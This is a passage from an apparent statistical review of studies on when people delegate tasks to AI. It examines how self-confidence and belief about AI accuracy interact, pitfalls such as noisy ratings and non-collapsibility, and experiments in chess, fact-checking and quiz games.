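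Much of the apparent effect on self-confidence could come from asking people whether they could do better than the author. Someone who thinks less of a joke's author will find it easier to say she could write a better joke, even if her opinion of her own sense of humour hasn't changed. Her answer already compares her with the author, whereas the comparison rule needs a separate estimate for each. A less comparative measure showed about half as large an effect as this question did. People who had seen a caption labelled as AI-made rated their own captions 0.22 standard deviations funnier. Reich and Teeny report that further studies with non-comparative questions also found the effect.

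The quality of the work affected people's confidence more than the AI label did. In one experiment, people's confidence that they could do better was 1.4 points higher when the caption was weak than when it was good, and 0.4 points higher when it was labelled as AI-made. In two other experiments, each with 800 people, the researchers described the creator as having more or less emotional depth or authenticity. People were less self-confident when the description was more favourable, whether the creator was an AI or a human. This is good evidence that a higher opinion of an AI can lower self-confidence.

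The effect may be small for the tasks in most delegation studies, because checking grammar and predicting incomes are closer to the factual paragraph than to a poem. People also rated the AI and the human about equally on the paragraph, so this result doesn't show how they respond to an AI they consider much better than themselves. By the same logic, such an AI should lower their self-confidence, which would again make the correlation negative.

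### Reasons to think well of the AI

The previous causes affect a person's self-confidence and her belief about the AI before she decides whether to delegate, but her wish to delegate may also affect both. If she wants to hand off a difficult decision, it is convenient to believe that the AI will make it well.

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied this in two experiments with 5,639 participants in total. Participants could choose between donating $5 for a mosquito net for one child and $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children, or they could delegate the choice to an AI or another participant, depending on their group. In the second experiment, half of the participants faced a real decision, with one in ten donations paid, and the other half only said what they would do.

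In that experiment, 27.8 per cent delegated when the alternative was an AI and 18.3 per cent when it was a person. Afterwards, everyone rated the AI's ability to make such decisions from 1 to 5, including those who could delegate only to a person. The average ratings were:

| Available delegate | Hypothetical decision | Real decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.63 | 2.81 |
| Another person | 2.47 | 2.47 |

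Participants rated the AI more highly when they could use it to avoid a real decision, which Hüholt and Szech interpret as self-serving belief. They assigned participants to groups at random, so the difference is unlikely to reflect participants' earlier views of AI. The difference is small, at 0.17 standard deviations, but the average includes everyone who kept the decision. If only the roughly 30 per cent who delegated a real decision to the AI had changed their minds, their ratings would have had to rise by about 0.6 points.

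The ratings can't show why people changed their minds. Those who faced a real decision and could delegate it to an AI had the most reason to think carefully about what the AI could do, and they may honestly have concluded that it was better than they first thought. Participants who delegated to the AI also rated it about 0.73 points higher than others did, but their good opinion of it may have led them to delegate, so the researchers did not use that comparison to test their hypothesis.

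Such a motive would probably produce a negative correlation between belief about the AI and self-confidence. Someone who wants to hand over a decision can justify it by thinking better of the AI or worse of herself, and someone who wants to keep it can do the reverse. The experiment doesn't test this directly. One of the three statements in the ability rating was that an AI could make a better decision "than I can", so a person could agree with it because she has a low opinion of herself.

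Participants have less room for such reasoning when they can see whether the AI was right, as they could in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. Even there, a participant who had just delegated a sentence had some reason to rate the AI highly, and the researchers then used that rating to predict her next choice.

### Habits of using rating scales

One person may use 80 to mean "fairly likely" while another uses 65. If each person uses the scale the same way for every question, people who rate themselves higher will also tend to rate the AI higher, even if they all have the same opinion of themselves and of the AI.

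To see how strong this could be, suppose a habit adds the same amount $h$ to both of a person's ratings. Let people's actual judgements of themselves and of the AI be uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 15 points, and let $h$ have a standard deviation of 10. The ratings will have a correlation of

$$\frac{10^2}{15^2 + 10^2} \approx 0.31.$$

That is close to the 0.29 that Carragher and colleagues found, so a moderate difference in habits could produce a correlation of that size on its own. But it may not have, because people who are generally optimistic, or who find a task easy, might sincerely expect both themselves and the AI to do well.

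There is little direct evidence on this point. Pescetelli and Yeung normalised participants' trust ratings to remove differences in how individuals respond. This is a common precaution, but it doesn't show how large those differences were. Researchers could estimate them by asking participants to rate a few unrelated things on the same slider, such as the chance of rain tomorrow, and checking whether the same people give high numbers throughout.

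A rating habit affects only the numbers people report. If a participant's habit adds 10 points to both ratings, the gap between them stays the same, so under the comparison rule she makes the same choice. A sentence that looks hard, however, can change whether she delegates it, because it changes what she expects. Comparing each person's ratings with her own average removes any constant habit. Spitzer and Holstein measure how far a person's ratings depart from her general ratings, which should also remove much of the habit if she used the earlier agreement scale in the same way as the later slider.

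### What would remove each source

Several of these sources can operate in the same study. Those that push the correlation in opposite directions may cancel out, so a correlation near zero doesn't show that people form the two judgements independently.

| Source | Likely sign | What would remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived difficulty | Positive | Compare ratings of the same item, or of items that look equally hard |
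| Agreement without feedback | Positive if the AI mostly agrees, otherwise often negative | Tell people how accurate the AI is, or hide its answers until they have given their ratings |
| Displayed AI confidence | Positive across AIs that display different confidence | Hide the AI's confidence; feedback on answers weakens the effect |
| Errors in joint answers | Positive | Give separate feedback on the person and the AI |
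| Comparison with the AI | Negative | Ask about one's own ability before showing the AI's work, without asking who is better |
| Wish to delegate or keep control | Probably negative | Ask for ratings before people know they can delegate |
| Rating habits | Positive, between people | Compare each person only with herself |

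## When does a regression containing both give a wrong answer?

Researchers put self-confidence and belief about the AI into one regression so that the coefficient on one doesn't pick up the effect of the other. The result can still be wrong if the ratings are noisy, or if the model mixes differences between people with changes in one person's judgement. It can also mislead if self-confidence affects delegation partly by changing belief about the AI. The coefficients Biswas and colleagues published can be used to estimate roughly how much some of these problems matter.

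### Leaving belief out

When Biswas and colleagues added belief to their model, the coefficient on self-confidence went from −1.12 to −1.54. In a linear regression, such a change follows an exact rule. Let $\delta$ be the number of points by which belief rises, on average, when self-confidence is one point higher. Then

$$\text{coefficient on self-confidence alone} = \beta_c + \beta_b\,\delta.$$

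A logistic regression follows this rule only approximately. Putting in the published figures gives

$$-1.12 = -1.54 + 1.92\,\delta, \qquad \text{so } \delta \approx 0.22.$$

If two participants hold the same belief about the AI's accuracy but one is 10 points more confident in herself, her log odds of delegating are 0.154 lower. But the more confident participant also tends to rate the AI about 2.2 points higher, which raises her log odds by 0.042. A regression that omits this belief therefore gives a difference of only 0.112.

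This is suppression: a predictor's estimated effect grows when researchers add a second, correlated predictor. It happens here because the two ratings tend to rise together but affect delegation in opposite directions. If confident people had rated the AI lower, with $\delta = -0.22$, the coefficient on self-confidence alone would have been about −1.96, and adding belief would have moved it closer to zero.

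If $\delta$ were 0.80, the two effects would cancel, and a study that measured only self-confidence would find no effect even though self-confidence affected every choice. Two studies can therefore get different results for self-confidence even when their participants decide in the same way.

Including belief in the regression does not remove bias from other omitted variables. Suppose self-confident people also prefer to stay in charge, so that the threshold $k$ in the comparison rule rises by 0.3 points for every point of self-confidence. The log odds of delegating are $(b - c - k)/s$, so the coefficient on self-confidence becomes $-1.3/s$ instead of $-1/s$. Self-confidence would then look 30 per cent more important than belief in the joint model, even though people weigh the two equally and the extra $0.3/s$ reflects a preference for control.

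### Why logistic coefficients can grow without any correlation

Part of the change from −1.12 to −1.54 would have occurred even if the two ratings had been unrelated. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) illustrates why with a small trial in two groups of patients:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated: died / survived | 9 / 1 | 5 / 5 | 14 / 6 |
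| Control: died / survived | 5 / 5 | 1 / 9 | 6 / 14 |
| Odds ratio | 9 | 9 | 5.4 |

Each group has ten treated patients and ten controls, so group and treatment are uncorrelated. But treatment multiplies the odds of death by 9 within each group and by 5.4 when the groups are combined. As log-odds coefficients, these are 2.2 and 1.7. Both are correct, because the first compares patients in the same group and the second compares all treated patients with all controls. The difference in risk is 40 percentage points both within each group and overall.

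Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. According to *Making apples from oranges*, it affects even an ideal randomised trial of any size if the added variable helps predict the outcome. For the same reason, Mood warned sociologists in *Logistic Regression* against directly comparing log-odds coefficients between models with different predictors.

*Logistic regression* (Buis, 2015) summarises the usual explanation, that the coefficients have no fixed unit. Logistic regression can be read as a model of a hidden tendency to delegate, measured in units that depend on how much randomness the predictors leave unexplained. In the comparison rule, the spread of that randomness is $s$, and the coefficients are $1/s$ and $-1/s$. If researchers leave belief out, its variation becomes part of the randomness, so $s$ grows and the coefficient on self-confidence moves closer to zero.

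The size of this effect can be estimated. If belief is uncorrelated with self-confidence, leaving it out multiplies a modest coefficient on self-confidence by roughly

$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{P(1-P)},$$

where $p$ is the chance of delegating at each level of belief and $P$ is its average. Suppose that people delegate half the time and that belief has a standard deviation of 25 points. With a belief coefficient of 1.92, the factor is about 0.95, which would turn −1.54 into −1.46. Even if half of the belief ratings were 0 and the other half 100, the widest spread possible, the factor would be 0.80 and the coefficient −1.23.

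Non-collapsibility therefore can't explain the whole change to −1.12. Allowing for it lowers the estimate of $\delta$ only from 0.22 to about 0.19, so the two ratings were probably positively correlated.

Effect modification could also explain the change. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) lists it alongside confounding and non-collapsibility as a cause of such shifts, and calls it a much more serious threat than non-collapsibility to anyone trying to detect confounding in this way. Here it would mean that the effect of self-confidence on delegation depends on what a person believes about the AI's accuracy. For example, someone who thinks an AI is nearly always wrong may keep the task however unsure she is of herself. The joint model has no term for this, so its coefficient on self-confidence is an average over everyone's beliefs.

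### Controlling for a noisy rating

A participant who rates the AI's accuracy at 70 might have rated it at 60 a minute later without having changed her mind. Measurement reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that reflects the judgement they are meant to measure. If ratings have a variance of 400, and 100 of that comes from random variation like this, their reliability is 0.75.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) examines how unreliable ratings affect claims that one variable predicts an outcome "over and above" another. Researchers usually base such a claim on a coefficient that remains significant after they control for the other variable. But they control only for a rating of the underlying judgement. If the rating is noisy, some of the judgement's effect remains, and the coefficient of any correlated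 predictor can include it.

Westfall and Yarkoni simulate a summer of 120 days in which more people drown in swimming pools on days when ice cream sales are high. Hot weather drives both, and the correlation between sales and drownings is 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces it to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.4, leaves a highly significant correlation of 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, ice cream sales appeared to predict drowning "over and above" heat in 92 per cent of runs.

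They regard a reliability of 0.4 as fairly typical for a single question in psychology. Averaging six equally reliable questions would raise it to 0.8. Delegation studies often measure self-confidence and belief about AI accuracy with one slider each, but nobody knows whether those sliders are as noisy as a typical questionnaire item.

The table shows, for several kinds of study, the chance of falsely finding that one construct predicts the outcome "over and above" the other. Each correlation listed is used both for the two constructs with each other and for the controlled construct with the outcome. A sound test would give a false finding 5 per cent of the time.

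| Sample size | Correlation | False findings, reliability 0.4 | False findings, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

Larger samples make the problem worse because they estimate the wrong quantity more precisely, which makes the leftover effect easier to detect. False findings are usually most common when the reliability of the ratings is between 0.3 and 0.7. With almost perfect ratings, little effect is left over, and with almost worthless ones, no relationship is strong enough to detect.

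In *Problems with “incremental validity”*, Gelman agrees that noisy controls don't remove all confounding, but he dislikes counting false positives because he doubts that any effect in such research is exactly zero. The problem also arises when the true effect isn't zero. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples with 100 people, the true partial correlation is 0.01, but the average estimate is 0.22.

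The same reasoning applies to studies that include both trust and belief in one regression. Suppose two ratings measure a single attitude, each with a reliability of 0.8, and that attitude has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. In more than 65 per cent of studies with 300 people, each rating will appear to predict the outcome separately. A researcher could easily conclude that trust predicts delegation beyond what belief predicts, when the two questions were noisy measures of the same opinion.

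Westfall and Yarkoni also criticise declaring one predictor more important than another because only the first is significant. When the two have equal partial correlations with the outcome, this method can wrongly find a difference in 50 to 65 per cent of studies at the worst sample sizes, and better measurement doesn't solve the problem. Researchers need to test the difference between the predictors' weights directly. In the face-recognition study by Carragher and colleagues, for example, only one of the two accuracy estimates was significantly related to improvement, but chance could explain the difference between their weights.

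### What noise could do to self-confidence and belief

An invented example can show whether noisy belief ratings could have produced the negative effect of self-confidence. Let people's true judgements of themselves and of the AI each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. Only belief affects the outcome, with a weight of 1. The self-confidence rating is perfect, but the belief rating has a reliability of $\alpha$ and its noise is purely random. In a large sample, a linear regression on both ratings gives self-confidence a coefficient of

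$$\frac{\rho\,(1-\alpha)}{1-\alpha\rho^2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.4$, this is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.4}{1 - 0.6 \times 0.16} \approx 0.18,$$

and the coefficient on belief is 0.56 instead of 1. Self-confidence has no effect at all in this example, but confident people also tend to think well of the AI, so their self-confidence carries information about belief that the noisy rating misses. If the correlation is −0.4, the false effect is −0.18.

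The false effect always has the same sign as the correlation between self-confidence and belief about the AI's accuracy. Biswas and colleagues' coefficients suggest that confident people also tended to rate the AI higher, so random noise in the belief ratings would have pushed the coefficient on self-confidence upwards. Such noise can't explain a coefficient of −1.54, and it may have made the negative effect look smaller than it is.

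Noise that affects both ratings can instead give the self-confidence rating a negative weight, even when self-confidence has no effect on delegation. In the earlier example, a rating habit with a standard deviation of 10 points adds the same amount to both ratings, and the two underlying judgements are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 15 points each. If delegation depends only on belief, with a weight of 1, the regression gives 0.76 for belief and −0.24 for self-confidence. The self-confidence rating partly reflects how high the person tends to rate things, so subtracting some of it helps to correct her rating of the AI.

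Self-confidence would not predict the outcome on its own in that example, but it did in the 2026 data, with a coefficient of −1.12. For belief to be the only real cause, people who were truly more confident would have to believe the AI was less accurate, with a correlation of roughly −0.7 if the two judgements varied equally. Rating habits would also have to vary slightly more than the judgements to make the ratings positively correlated. A simpler explanation is that self-confidence, or something that goes with it such as a liking for control, reduces delegation.

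Random noise can still distort the comparison of the two weights. Suppose now that people follow the comparison rule, with true weights of +1 on belief and −1 on self-confidence. Their judgements again have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.4, but the reliability is 0.8 for belief ratings and 0.5 for self-confidence ratings. The variances of the ratings are then $1/0.8 = 1.25$ and $1/0.5 = 2$, and the coefficients are

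$$\hat\beta_b = \frac{2 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.6}{1.25 \times 2 - 0.4^2} \approx 0.62,$$

$$\hat\beta_c = -\frac{1.25 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.6}{1.25 \times 2 - 0.4^2} \approx -0.42.$$

Belief appears to have almost one and a half times the weight of self-confidence, although their true weights are equal. A larger sample would only make this wrong ratio more precise. If the reliabilities were swapped, self-confidence would appear to matter more by the same factor.

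Delegation studies may well measure self-confidence and belief about AI accuracy with unequal reliability. Self-confidence ratings may be noisier if participants get less feedback on their own performance than on the AI's, or answer a vaguer question about themselves. But people know themselves better than they know a new AI system, so their ratings of the AI could be noisier instead.

### Differences between people and changes within them

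Suppose one participant's belief about the AI's accuracy varies between 50 and 60, and she delegates 20 per cent of the time at either level. Another participant's belief varies between 70 and 80, and he delegates 50 per cent of the time at either level. Pooling their choices shows that higher belief goes with more delegation, but only because the two people differ. Within each person, belief has no effect, so a message that raised the first participant's belief from 50 to 60 would not change how often she delegates.

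The comparison rule describes what one person does as her judgements change. Differences between people can have other causes, such as rating habits or a general enthusiasm for technology. The main joint model doesn't separate these differences from changes over time, and neither does the alternative version, which allows for similarity among one person's choices. The two versions' similar coefficients therefore aren't evidence that the relationship holds within individuals. Biswas and colleagues don't report a joint model of delegation that compares each person only with herself.

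They do report such an analysis for a different question, which is whether people's belief at the end of one task carries over to the start of the next. The answer depends heavily on the model:

| Model | Rise in starting belief per 10 points of earlier belief | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Mixed model | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Participant fixed effects | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The pooled regression estimates the slope without accounting for who gave each rating. The mixed model gives each person a separate baseline but assumes that these baselines are unrelated to earlier belief. That assumption is doubtful, because someone who generally thinks well of AI will give high ratings both at the end of one task and at the start of the next. Fixed effects remove each person's average and use only changes within each person.

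The fixed-effects result suggests that much of the 3 to 4 point carry-over claimed in the abstract comes from stable differences between people. A good experience with grammar may therefore do little to raise someone's expectations for travel planning. But the fixed-effects estimate is too low, because it uses only two observations per person, the starting beliefs in the second and third tasks.

A participant might start her second task, travel planning, in an unusually good mood and rate the AI 15 points higher than she otherwise would. Beliefs change slowly, so part of that increase remains at the end of the task, and that final rating is the predictor for her third task. By then, her mood is back to normal. Compared with her own average, her predictor is high and her outcome is low, so her mood has created a negative relationship that partly cancels any real carry-over.

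With two observations per person, the bias is approximately

$$-\frac{\lambda\,\sigma^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\Delta)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of temporary swings in starting belief, $\lambda$ is the share of a swing that lasts until the end of the task, and $\Delta$ is the change in final belief from one task to the next. Suppose that $\sigma$ is 15 points, $\lambda$ is 0.3 and $\Delta$ has a standard deviation of 25 points. The bias is then $-0.3 \times 225/625 \approx -0.11$, and a true carry-over of 1.5 points per 10 would appear as 0.4. The true figure probably lies somewhere between the fixed-effects and mixed-model estimates.

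Delegation could show a similar gap between the pooled and within-person results. It could also show no gap, because each person made 30 choices and received new evidence about the AI after each one. The bias would be smaller in a within-person model of these choices, because it shrinks as the number of observations per person grows.

### When self-confidence works through belief

Without feedback, confident people may come to believe an AI is accurate because it agrees with them. Self-confidence then affects delegation partly through this belief, which makes the belief a mediator. Self-confidence makes people keep tasks, but it also makes them somewhat more willing to delegate by raising their belief about the AI's accuracy.

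Rohrer (2018), in *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation*, warns researchers not to control for a mediator when estimating a cause's total effect. Controlling for belief leaves only the direct effect of self-confidence. If self-confidence caused the whole association between the ratings in the 2026 data, −1.54 would be its direct effect and −1.12 its total effect. A training course that raised self-confidence by 20 points would then reduce the odds of delegating by about 20 per cent, not the 27 per cent the joint model implies. Agreement with the AI probably mattered little in that experiment, but self-confidence could affect belief in other ways.

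If confident people come to think less of the AI, controlling for belief makes self-confidence look less important than it is. Suppose 10 extra points of self-confidence lower belief by 3 points. With the joint model's coefficients, the total effect is

$$-1.54 - 0.3 \times 1.92 \approx -2.12,$$

and the joint model leaves out more than a quarter of it. Belief can lose part of its effect in the same way. Reich and Teeny found that people felt less capable after reading a favourable description of an AI creator. If such a description also makes them delegate more because they feel less capable, a model that holds self-confidence constant will miss that part of the effect.

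The right coefficient depends on the question. A researcher testing whether people weigh the two judgements equally needs the direct effects. An employer deciding whether to run a training course needs the total effect, including any part that comes from the course changing people's opinion of the AI.

Controlling for a mediator can also distort the direct effect. Suppose that self-confidence and enthusiasm for technology both raise belief, and that enthusiasm also raises delegation. If two participants both give the AI a high rating of 70, the less self-confident one is more likely to be an enthusiast, because self-confidence is less likely to explain her rating. So among people with equal beliefs, the less self-confident tend to be more enthusiastic and delegate more for that reason. In the joint model, this extra delegation appears as an effect of low self-confidence.

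Rohrer calls a variable with two such causes a collider. In this example, controlling for it would make the coefficient on self-confidence too negative, so part of the change from −1.12 to −1.54 could be new bias rather than the removal of old bias. Randomly assigning some people to a confidence-raising exercise would show the exercise's total effect but wouldn't solve this problem, because their enthusiasm would still influence what they believed about the AI.

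### Better data and better models

Repeated ratings can help researchers investigate which judgement affects the other. Rohrer notes that with only one measurement of each, it can be impossible to tell a confounder from a mediator. Biswas and colleagues collected both ratings after every trial. Researchers could use these data to test whether, among people who held the same belief after the fourth trial, those who were more confident at that point held a higher belief after the fifth. They could then swap the two ratings and repeat the test. A third cause could still produce either pattern, but the results would make some explanations less plausible.

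Another use of repeated ratings is person-mean centring, which splits each rating into a person's average and her current departure from it:

$$\text{log odds} = \beta_0 + W_b\,(b-\bar b) + W_c\,(c-\bar c) + B_b\,\bar b + B_c\,\bar c.$$

The $W$ coefficients describe changes within a person and the $B$ coefficients describe differences between people. Under the comparison rule, $W_b$ and $W_c$ should be equal in size and opposite in sign. A person's constant rating habits affect only their averages. If the $B$ coefficients differ clearly from the $W$ coefficients, people who give high ratings probably differ from others in something besides the two judgements.

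However, centring makes random noise a larger share of the variance. Suppose a rating has a variance of 400, of which 250 comes from stable differences between people, 100 from real changes of mind and 50 from noise. The rating's overall reliability is $350/400 = 0.88$. Centring removes the stable differences, so the reliability of the departures from each person's average is only $100/150 = 0.67$. A person's average also includes ratings she gave after the choice, which the choice may have influenced.

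Latent-variable models deal with noise directly. Researchers ask several questions about the same judgement, estimate the noise from how much the answers disagree, and relate the outcome to the underlying judgement that the answers share. Westfall and Yarkoni tried this on 604 adults who had completed two personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things. Both questionnaires were meant to measure three of the same traits, including extraversion. In ordinary regressions, the two versions of a trait often predicted behaviour independently of each other, but in the latent-variable model they almost never did.

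Such models need more data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.2, a researcher needs about 200 people if the control variable is perfectly reliable. If its reliability is 0.4, the researcher needs about 2,300 people when the constructs have a correlation of 0.7, and about 300 when they have a correlation of 0.3. Judging by the small value of $\delta$, self-confidence and belief may be closer to the case that needs 300.

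Gelman supports using latent variables but not the advice to adopt structural equation modelling, the family of methods that Westfall and Yarkoni used. He thinks it often makes things worse, because researchers use it to separate effects that their data can't separate. Yarkoni replied in the comments that he also dislikes much of what people do with these models, but that accounting for noise is still a big improvement on ordinary regression. The danger for delegation studies is that a person's rating habit can affect their answers on several sliders, and the model would treat that habit as part of the judgement unless the researcher allowed for it.

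When a study has only one question per judgement, researchers can't estimate the noise in this way. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend a sensitivity analysis, in which researchers assume different reliabilities and see whether the conclusion changes. The next table shows a linear version of this analysis for the 2026 coefficients. It assumes that the two ratings are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.22, and that the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other.

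| Reliability of belief | Reliability of self-confidence | Corrected weight of belief | Corrected weight of self-confidence | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 | −1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 | −2.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.9 | −3.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.3 | −2.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.1 | −4.5 | 1.1 |

Self-confidence keeps a clear negative weight in every row, but belief has the larger weight in only four of the five. If belief ratings have a reliability of 0.8, the two weights are equal in size when the reliability of self-confidence is about 0.63. Below that, self-confidence has the larger weight.

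## Why do other studies give self-confidence the larger part?

If people weigh self-confidence and belief about AI accuracy about equally, as the 2026 joint model allows, some studies will find by chance that one matters more, and some the other. Two results, one from chess and one from fact-checking, need more explanation than chance, because the researchers attributed little or no influence to people's view of the AI. In both experiments, people saw the AI's recommendation before they decided.

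### Misplaced blame in chess

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, concluded that self-confidence, not confidence in the AI, drives whether people accept or reject an AI's suggestions. The study is several years old, and its AI was a chess program, not a chatbot.

*Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The researchers recruited 100 people who knew the rules of chess and gave each 30 puzzles. In each puzzle, the participant chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and then made her final move. She then learned from a message whether the final move was advantageous. She gained 5 points if it was and lost 5 if it wasn't, and she won a prize if her total was above 40.

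The researchers controlled the AI's quality with Stockfish, a strong chess engine. A good suggestion was the engine's top-ranked move, and a bad one was its seventh-ranked move, which was always disadvantageous. Half of the participants got good suggestions 80 per cent of the time for 20 puzzles and then 20 per cent of the time for the last ten. The other half had the two rates in the opposite order.

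After every puzzle, participants answered "How good are you in making good chess moves?" and the same question about the AI, on a five-point scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". These questions match each other better than the pair Biswas and colleagues used, but both are about general skill, not the move on the board.

Chong and colleagues used the data to model how experience changes each kind of confidence from puzzle to puzzle. They found that people often blamed themselves for the results of bad advice. This lowered their self-confidence, so they relied even more on an AI that was performing badly.

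The feedback made this mistake easy to make. A participant who gave up a good move of her own for a bad suggestion learned only that her final move was bad, even though the researchers also recorded whether her first move had been good.

A small calculation shows how the cycle could work. Suppose that half of a player's own moves are good, that 20 per cent of the AI's suggestions are good, and that she accepts a share $a$ of them. Her final moves are then good at a rate of

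$$0.5\,(1-a) + 0.2\,a = 0.5 - 0.3\,a.$$

If she accepts 40 per cent of the suggestions, 38 per cent of her final moves are good, but if she accepts 80 per cent, only 26 per cent are good. If she treats these results as a measure of her own skill, she will rate her skill lower the more she accepts, which gives her a reason to accept more. With an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, the effect reverses and the rate of good moves is $0.5 + 0.3a$. Accepting advice now makes her feel more skilled, so she accepts less of it. Mistaking the combined results for one's own skill therefore leads people to use a bad AI too much and a good one too little.

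But self-blame starts the cycle only if her self-confidence falls further than her confidence in the AI, or counts for more when she decides whether to delegate. If each failure lowered both equally and she gave them equal weight, the gap between them would stay the same, and so would her behaviour.

The same group got a different result when people designed trusses, frameworks of bars like those that hold up a roof. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, designers' confidence in themselves and their confidence in the AI both affected whether they accepted its input, but in opposite directions. Their self-confidence also fell when the AI's accuracy changed, even if the AI improved. Misplaced blame can't easily explain a fall after an improvement, since a better AI should have given designers fewer failures to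 blame themselves for.

### Two ways to underuse a fact-checking AI

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised January 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky paid people online to judge whether statements were true or false. In some conditions, participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. The estimates were calibrated, so about 80 per cent of the statements the AI rated at 80 per cent were true.

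When the AI was confident, people who saw its estimate made more mistakes than they would have by simply following it. They may have overrated their own evidence about the statement or underrated the AI's.

Suppose that true and false statements are equally common, and that a participant half-remembers a fact that makes a particular statement twice as likely to be false as true. The table shows the probability she should give that the statement is true, and the probability she would give if she made either error.

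| How she combines the evidence | AI's estimate is 50% | AI's estimate is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 33% | 67% |
| Treats her own evidence as three times as strong | 14% | 40% |
| Treats the AI's 80% as if it were 60% | 33% | 43% |

Both errors lead her to call the second statement false when she should call it true, so her choice alone doesn't reveal which one she made. We can distinguish them by how much her odds that the statement is true change when the AI's estimate changes. When the estimate rises from 50 to 80 per cent, her odds should become four times as high. If she overrates her own evidence, they do, rising from 1:6 to 4:6. If she doubts the AI, they rise only from 2:4 to 3:4.

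Researchers cannot see how strong a participant's private evidence is, so Agarwal and colleagues used two conditions, one with the AI's estimate and one without it. The answers people gave without the AI helped to show how much they could tell on their own. From both sets of answers, the researchers estimated the rule people used to combine their own evidence with the AI's. People reacted too strongly to their own evidence but about as strongly as they should to the AI's, so nearly all of the underuse of the AI came from overconfidence in their own information.

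This method assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way. If some participants copied the AI and others ignored it, a single rule would describe neither group. The method also assumes that, apart from any change in effort, seeing the AI's estimate doesn't alter a person's own evidence. Suppose someone sees an estimate of 10 per cent and searches her memory for reasons why the statement is false. If she finds some, her own evidence has moved towards the AI's view, but the method would count the change as a response to the AI. People who underrated the AI could then appear to use it properly.

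The researchers found that people made less effort when they had accurate AI information, but this had little effect on the quality of their own evidence. They also note that Agarwal and other colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2023, attributing underuse of AI to too little confidence in the AI's information.

Agarwal and colleagues inferred overconfidence in this experiment from how far people's probabilities moved, not from self-ratings. Someone can react too strongly to a half-remembered fact and still describe herself as a mediocre fact-checker.

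### Asking for advice and then using it

The first experiment by Colombatto and colleagues measured both judgements before people had seen any advice. The 200 participants each planned four events. For each event, they rated their confidence in themselves and in generative AI, and could then request an AI-written plan. They requested one for 81 per cent of the events.

In a joint model of these requests, the coefficient was −1.68 for self-confidence and 1.64 for confidence in the AI, with standard errors of 0.32 and 0.27. The researchers had divided each rating by its standard deviation, so the similar sizes of the coefficients mean that a typical difference in one rating mattered about as much as a typical difference in the other. A one-point difference may not have mattered equally on both scales.

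The measure of confidence in the AI also captured some self-confidence. It averaged two ratings, one of the AI's information for planning the event and one of how confident people were in working with AI on it. The ratings had a correlation of 0.77, which is a good statistical reason to combine them. But someone may doubt that she can work well with an AI because she doubts herself.

Colombatto and colleagues measured how similar people's final plans were to the advice they had received, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rise of one standard deviation in self-confidence went with a fall of 0.03 in similarity, and the same rise in confidence in the AI went with an increase of 0.02. The association looks slightly stronger for self-confidence, but the difference is only about one standard error, judging by the published test statistics and assuming independent errors.

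### Muting an AI teammate

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both kinds of decision among 23 experienced quiz players, who competed in 24 matches with 16 AI agents. Each team chose two agents as teammates.

On some questions, teams raced to answer as the quizmaster read out clues, from hard to easy. Any player, including AI teammates, could buzz in at any point, but one wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question. A team could mute an AI agent for the rest of the game, so leaving it active meant letting it answer without knowing its answer in advance. The researchers analysed 387 of these delegation decisions.

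The team that won the race then got a three-part bonus question. For each part, the human players agreed on an answer, then saw their two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. This produced 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's suggestion.

An agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it. Teams also muted agents more often on topics where AI tended to fail, such as music. Compared with the best strategy in hindsight, 73 per cent of muting decisions came too late, which suggests that teams relied on their agents too much. On the bonus questions, they erred more towards relying on AI too little. They missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an AI's right one, and gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one at a rate of 1.7 per cent.

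The same people tended to favour the AI before seeing its answer and themselves afterwards, but the evidence for both tendencies is weaker than it looks. A team that has to see some wrong answers before muting an agent can hardly mute it at the ideal moment. Much of the reluctance to switch answers may also have been reasonable. When a team's wrong answer matched one agent's, the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but two players rarely invent the same wrong answer in a quiz without multiple-choice options, so a match usually suggests that the answer is right.

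The researchers based these results on what teams did rather than on ratings of self-confidence or belief. The matches can therefore show that an AI's record affects delegation, but not how much it matters compared with a player's self-confidence.

Here are the verdicts side by side:

| Task | Decision | Measures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | Advice-taking | Matching ratings of one's own and the AI's skill | Self-confidence directs acceptance, and confidence in the AI doesn't |
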